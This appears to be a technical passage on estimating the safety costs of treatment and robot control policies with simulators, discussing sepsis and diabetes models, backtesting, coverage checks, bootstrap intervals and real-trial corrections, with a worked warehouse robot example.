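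The simulated policy may also differ from the one patients would experience, because hospitals would use a system like the AI Clinician to advise doctors, who can ignore it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares how often critical-care physicians chose the best treatment with how often they would have done so by always following the advice. To estimate the safety cost of such a system, an evaluator would need to model how doctors respond to it and run that model together with the simulated patient.

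### Mechanistic simulators and regulators

A mechanistic simulator starts from equations for how the body works. The leading example is UVA/Padova, a type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Its equations describe how the gut absorbs glucose from a meal, how injected insulin reaches the blood, and how glucose and insulin interact. Researchers estimated many of the parameters from experiments where they controlled the meals and measured the response. The predicted effect of insulin therefore does not depend on which patients doctors chose to treat more heavily.

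In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of insulin-control algorithms, but not for human studies. A developer can run an algorithm on virtual adults, adolescents and children and measure how often their blood glucose falls dangerously low, which is a natural safety cost.

Mechanistic models have errors too. They can leave out exercise, illness or a forgotten meal, and their virtual patients may vary less than real ones. For sepsis, no comparable model covers the whole course of the disease. CVSim can calculate how fluid changes blood pressure, but it does not simulate the infection or predict death. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) is a simulator built from real sepsis records, but its developers warn that it is only for comparing algorithms, not for studying sepsis or guiding treatment.

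Regulators have treated learned models more cautiously. The FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models in medical device applications covers models based on physical or biological principles and excludes purely data-driven ones. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method that uses a learned model inside a randomized trial. The model, often described as a digital twin, predicts how each participant would fare without the new treatment, and the analysis adjusts for that prediction. Because treatment is still assigned at random, a poor prediction makes the trial less precise but does not favour either group.

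No regulator appears to have accepted rollouts in a purely learned patient model as sufficient evidence that a treatment policy is safe. None of the sepsis studies above compared a new policy's simulated death rate with the results of a trial. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) proposes a route from learning on past records to testing with current patients. In a cautious first stage, researchers would see the system's recommendations but the treating doctors would not. The researchers could then measure how often the policy departs from usual care and ask the doctors what they knew about those patients that the record left out.

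## Checking a learned simulator against known outcomes

The AI Clinician's simulator reproduced the doctors' death rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, but its data came from those doctors' decisions. Such a check supports a safety estimate for a new policy only if it tests the simulator in situations similar to the ones the policy will face.

### One-step accuracy and replayed actions

A held-out test measures the model's average next-step prediction error over the states the logging policy visited. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, suggest weighting each held-out error by how much more or less likely the candidate policy was than the logging policy to act as recorded. In the earlier example, where all of the warehouse model's error is on the walkway, this weighting raises the average error from 0.1 percent to the 1.8 percent that the candidate would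 face. Computing the weights requires the logging policy's action probabilities, and the weighted test can't measure the model's error in places missing from the log.

Replaying a whole episode's recorded actions in the model detects compounding errors. However, the logging policy chose all of those actions, so a model that ignores the action can pass. A simulator that fails the test may still be useful, because a policy that reacts to the simulated state can correct some of the drift, as in the cart-pole experiment.

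In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort tests of world models into eight levels by how directly they bear on decisions. Checking predictions against recorded futures is at the second-lowest level. The fifth level tests whether a different action in the same situation causes the right change. They consider this level a strong candidate for the minimum requirement. On a similar test, the robot model that Xu and colleagues trained on standard data did no better than chance, scoring a random successful action sequence higher than a random failing one 49.5 percent of the time.

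An evaluator can approximate this test with logged data by finding nearly identical situations in which the logging policy took different actions, then checking whether the model predicts the recorded difference in outcomes. This works only if the logging policy varied its actions, and hidden confounding can distort the recorded difference.

### Backtesting past policies

The strongest offline check is a backtest, which simulates earlier policies whose real costs appear in the records:

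1. Choose a past policy with enough service records to show its real cost.
2. Fit the simulator only to data from before that policy entered service.
3. Roll out the policy from the starting conditions of its service period, with the same horizon and cost rule.
4. Compare the simulated cost with the recorded cost, and note which is higher.
5. Repeat for other past policies.

Without step 2, the simulator could pass by reproducing outcomes it had already seen.

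In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) tested an Amazon inventory simulator against two completed deployments of ordering policies, covering about 20,000 and 100,000 products. The simulator calculates stock with written equations instead of a neural network. The researchers gave it the real demand and delivery times and restarted it from recorded stock levels each week. Its average error in the total volume of arriving goods was 13.2 percent in one deployment and 11.8 percent in the other.

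Results for individual products in the first deployment were less even. On the best-fitting line, real orders were about 0.70 times simulated orders and real arrivals were 0.67 times simulated arrivals, while real sales were close to simulated sales. The simulator was therefore least accurate for the quantities that depend most directly on the policy's choices. It was also more accurate for products run under the new policy than for those kept under the old one, so a simulator that is accurate for one policy may be less accurate for another.

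*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a model of users, trained only on data from an old policy, that predicted how 200,000 simulated users would respond to a new one. The confidence intervals from the simulation overlapped with those from a live test on 134,000 real users. The paper limits its conclusion to cases where the training data is reasonably varied and the new policy does not differ radically from the old one.

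The warehouse can use a backtest to see how the simulator's error changes as policies become riskier. Suppose the warehouse has run four versions of its robot software, each with a higher speed limit than the last. The budget is 10 near misses a day.

| Speed limit | Recorded near misses a day | Simulated near misses a day | Simulated divided by recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 2 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
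| 1.5 m/s | 4 | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| 2.0 m/s | 7 | 4.9 | 0.70 |
| 2.5 m/s | 11 | 6.05 | 0.55 |
| 3.0 m/s (candidate) | unknown | 6.6 | unknown |

The candidate's simulated cost is within the budget. Dividing it by the average ratio of simulated to true cost, 0.76, gives 8.7, which is still within the budget, but dividing it by the ratio for the most similar version gives 12. If the ratio kept falling and reached 0.40 at 3 metres per second, the true cost would be 16.5. Ten thousand more rollouts would not settle whether the candidate is within the budget, because the ratios come from four policies, all slower than the candidate.

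Backtests also tend to include few dangerous policies, since most policies in service have passed a safety review. Versions that the operator withdrew after an accident are therefore especially useful. When events are rare, the recorded cost is uncertain. If a past policy had 12 collisions in its whole time in service, the 95 percent interval for its expected number is about 6 to 21, so the backtest could not detect that a simulator was wrong by a third.

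### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A simulator that halves every policy's cost, as in an earlier example, still ranks the policies perfectly, and the Pearson correlation between predicted and true costs is also perfect. But with a budget of 10, policies with true costs of 12 and 16 would appear safe, because their predicted costs would be 6 and 8.

Research on robot simulators often emphasizes ranking. Ma and colleagues use the correlation between simulated and real success rates as a key measure in *GigaWorld-1*. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match but considers the results valuable for ranking. Ranking is enough for a developer choosing which of two versions to improve, but checking a policy against a cost budget requires an accurate estimate of the cost itself.

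Plotting simulated against real results shows errors in the level. *DreamTrue* compares predicted with true success rates in 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. For the baseline video model, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{predicted} = 0.919 \times \text{true} + 0.087$$

On this line, a policy that never succeeds appears to succeed 8.7 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time appears to succeed 91.4 percent of the time, so the model overestimates the worst policies most. The line for the DreamTrue model was close to the ideal, and its average error was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline.

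Learned simulators can also underestimate success rates. *PrimeSim* tested another video model whose success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the reference simulator, but it underestimated the success rates of the three best of eight policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. The same correction would not fix both models, so each simulator needs its own backtest.

A model that ranks existing policies well may also rank new ones poorly. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* tested 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, and the model ordered about 98 percent of pairs correctly on one task and 90 percent on the other. The experimenters then continued training ten policies per task inside the model. Average true returns fell by 22.4 and 28.5, but simulated returns fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. One policy's true return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while its simulated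 return rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9.

### Measuring coverage

The evaluator can also measure how much of the estimate comes from situations unlike those in the log, for example by computing the distance from each simulated step to the nearest logged steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simple version that averages the distance to the nearest logged actions, but warns that real systems should also account for the state. The state matters because the log may contain many speeds of 3 metres per second in empty aisles but none near workers.

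A reasonable cut-off is the distance that only 1 percent of held-out logged steps exceed. The evaluator then reports the share of simulated steps beyond it and the share of the estimated cost that those steps contribute. Suppose 3 percent of the candidate's simulated steps are beyond the cut-off and account for 4.0 of its 6.6 simulated near misses a day. If the real cost of those steps were more than 1.85 times the simulated cost, and the other 2.6 near misses were accurate, the candidate would exceed its budget of 10.

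A low predicted cost in unfamiliar states may also mean that the model can't predict harm there. For example, 20 percent of the steps might be far from the log and contribute nothing to the 6.6. The true cost would then exceed the budget if those steps were about 2.1 times as costly as the familiar ones.

These figures depend on where the simulated robot goes, so they miss hazards that the rollouts never reach, such as the forklift bay in the earlier corner example. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can run the candidate policy on logged states and count how often it chooses an action unlike any logged in similar states. This check would flag the candidate's speed at the corner even if no simulated robot slid.

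*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains a classifier to tell logged steps from the candidate's simulated ones. The classifier's probabilities give each logged step a weight $w_i$, which estimates how much more often the candidate would be there. The effective sample size is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the warehouse routes, the 50 walkway deliveries each have a weight of 18 and the 950 aisle deliveries each have a weight of 0.105. The 1,000 logged deliveries therefore give an effective sample size of only about 62 for evaluating the candidate. The survey suggests a minimum of 200 as a practical default, and a higher minimum where the stakes are higher.

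In the survey's worked example, 5,000 episodes of random movement on a small grid gave an effective sample size of 74. Adding 200 episodes that mostly followed the candidate policy raised it to 312. But collecting them meant running that policy, which an operator may not be able to do safely. The survey also notes that these coverage measures lack rigorous confidence intervals when a model has to generalize between states.

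*SC3-Eval* (2026) ends a rollout when the video model's uncertainty passes a threshold, which happened in about 4.9 percent of rollouts. Ignoring the rest of those episodes would lower the estimated safety cost. If each of them contained a collision, the expected cost per delivery would rise by 0.049, almost all of a 0.05 budget. The evaluator can report two estimates, one assuming no collisions in the unfinished rollouts and one assuming a collision in each.

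### Bootstrap intervals over refitted models

Refitting the model to resampled logs gives a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty from limited data. Hanna and colleagues repeat the resampling procedure from an earlier section 2,000 times. Applied to a cost, their method sets the upper limit at the value that 95 percent of the estimates fall below.

One study tested confidence limits of this kind on two small control tasks, repeating the procedure 400 times on one and 100 times on the other. The limits were wrong in roughly the permitted 5 percent of cases, except with extremely little data. When the type of model used could not represent the true dynamics, however, the limit quickly settled on the wrong value. The error made the limit too cautious in this test, but an error in the other direction would be unsafe.

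The intervals also depend on how the model handles missing data. In one task, an underpowered car has to climb a hill and receives a penalty for every step before it arrives. If the log lacked an action in some state, the model treated the car as staying where it was, which made the policy look worse. In the warehouse, the same assumption would make a policy look safer, because a robot that stays still cannot collide with anything.

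An interval can be narrow and still wrong if every refitted model makes the same error. In the earlier example of stopping distances, a straight line fitted to speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second predicts a distance of about 2.5 metres at 3 metres per second, but the robot needs 4.5. Suppose the log contains 1,000 stops, with a measurement error of 5 cm. Lines fitted to resampled logs give a 95 percent interval from about 2.51 to 2.57 metres. If a worker is standing 3 metres ahead, nearly every refitted model predicts that the robot stops in time.

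If a log contains 50 uses of the shortcut and no accidents, every bootstrap resample also contains none, and a model based on counts gives an interval from zero to zero. Yet the hazard could be as high as 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) note in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that bootstrap intervals are guaranteed to be correct given enough data and coverage, but that these conditions often do not hold in practice.

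### Correcting the simulated mean with real trials

A small number of real trials can correct an error in the level that the log cannot reveal. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. The evaluator runs $n$ real trials, simulates the same $n$ situations, and simulates $N$ further ones. With $Y_i$ as the real cost and $f_i$ as the simulated cost, the estimate is

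$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

The second term is the simulator's average error in the paired trials. Suppose the candidate policy averages 6.6 near misses a day over 1,000 simulated days. The warehouse then runs it for 20 supervised days and counts an average of 12.1 a day, while simulations of those days average 6.8. The correction is 5.3, and the corrected estimate is 11.9. If the daily differences have a standard deviation of 3, the 95 percent interval is 10.5 to 13.3, which is above the budget of 10. The 20 real days alone, with a standard deviation of 5, would give an interval of 9.8 to 14.4, which includes the budget.

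Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to handle other objects. They used a physics simulator, not a learned one. They ran both real and simulated trials on 60 objects, with five real attempts per object, and only simulated trials on up to 700 more. The 90 percent interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16.

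The method needed over 25 percent fewer real trials to reach the same precision for this policy, and over 20 percent fewer for a second one. The interval stops narrowing after a few hundred extra simulations, because the correction still relies on 60 objects. The gain also depends on how well simulated and real results correlate across situations. The correlation was 0.72 for the first policy but about −0.05 in another test, where the simulations did not help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to finer manipulation tasks.

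This kind of agreement may be weak in long episodes. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* compared pairs of policies, starting both from the same states in the hope that the model's errors would cancel. After 500 steps, the correlation between the errors for the two policies was only 0.007 on one task and 0.090 on the other, because the policies had diverged. Even with the largest number of real episodes, the method's cautious intervals were enough to choose between the policies in only 13.2 percent of comparisons on one task and none on the other.

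Simulated estimates of rare harms are harder to correct. If 60 real deliveries and their simulated copies all finish without a collision, the correction is zero, although the true collision rate could be as high as 4.9 percent. Paired trials are more useful for frequent events such as near misses.

Records collected after deployment can serve the same purpose. Wang and colleagues waited four weeks, then repeatedly fitted a line relating their forecasts to the real outcomes and used it to adjust the next forecast. In the best case, this cut the error from 9.4 to 6.9 percent. If the forecasts were of a safety cost, any harm in those first four weeks would already have happened.

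### What a report should state

*Towards Safe World Models*, the October 2026 survey, argues that a violation rate has no stable meaning unless the report specifies the constraint, the horizon, the denominator, the reference distribution and how to interpret the confidence level. For the warehouse candidate, these entries and the results of the checks could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
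| Constraint | No moving robot within half a metre of a person; each breach costs 1 |
| Horizon | Complete deliveries of 100 steps |
| Denominator | One working day of 2,000 deliveries |
| Reference distribution | Starting conditions logged from March to June, without the winter peak |
| Estimate | 6.6 simulated, 11.9 after correction |
| Confidence | 95 percent interval from 10.5 to 13.3, based on 20 supervised days |
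| Coverage | 3 percent of steps far from the log, contributing 61 percent of the simulated cost |
| Backtest | Simulated cost between 0.55 and 0.95 of the real cost for four slower versions |

The denominator can change which policy looks safer. A faster robot that completes more deliveries may have more near misses per day but fewer per delivery. The reference distribution matters just as much, since an estimate based on quiet months does not apply to crowded aisles in December.

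The survey also recommends reporting raw event counts, because zero events in 60 trials is much weaker evidence than zero in 60,000. It recommends separate results for normal operation, natural changes in conditions, rare hazards and deliberate attacks. A combined rate for stress tests and ordinary deliveries would depend on how many of each the evaluator chose to run.
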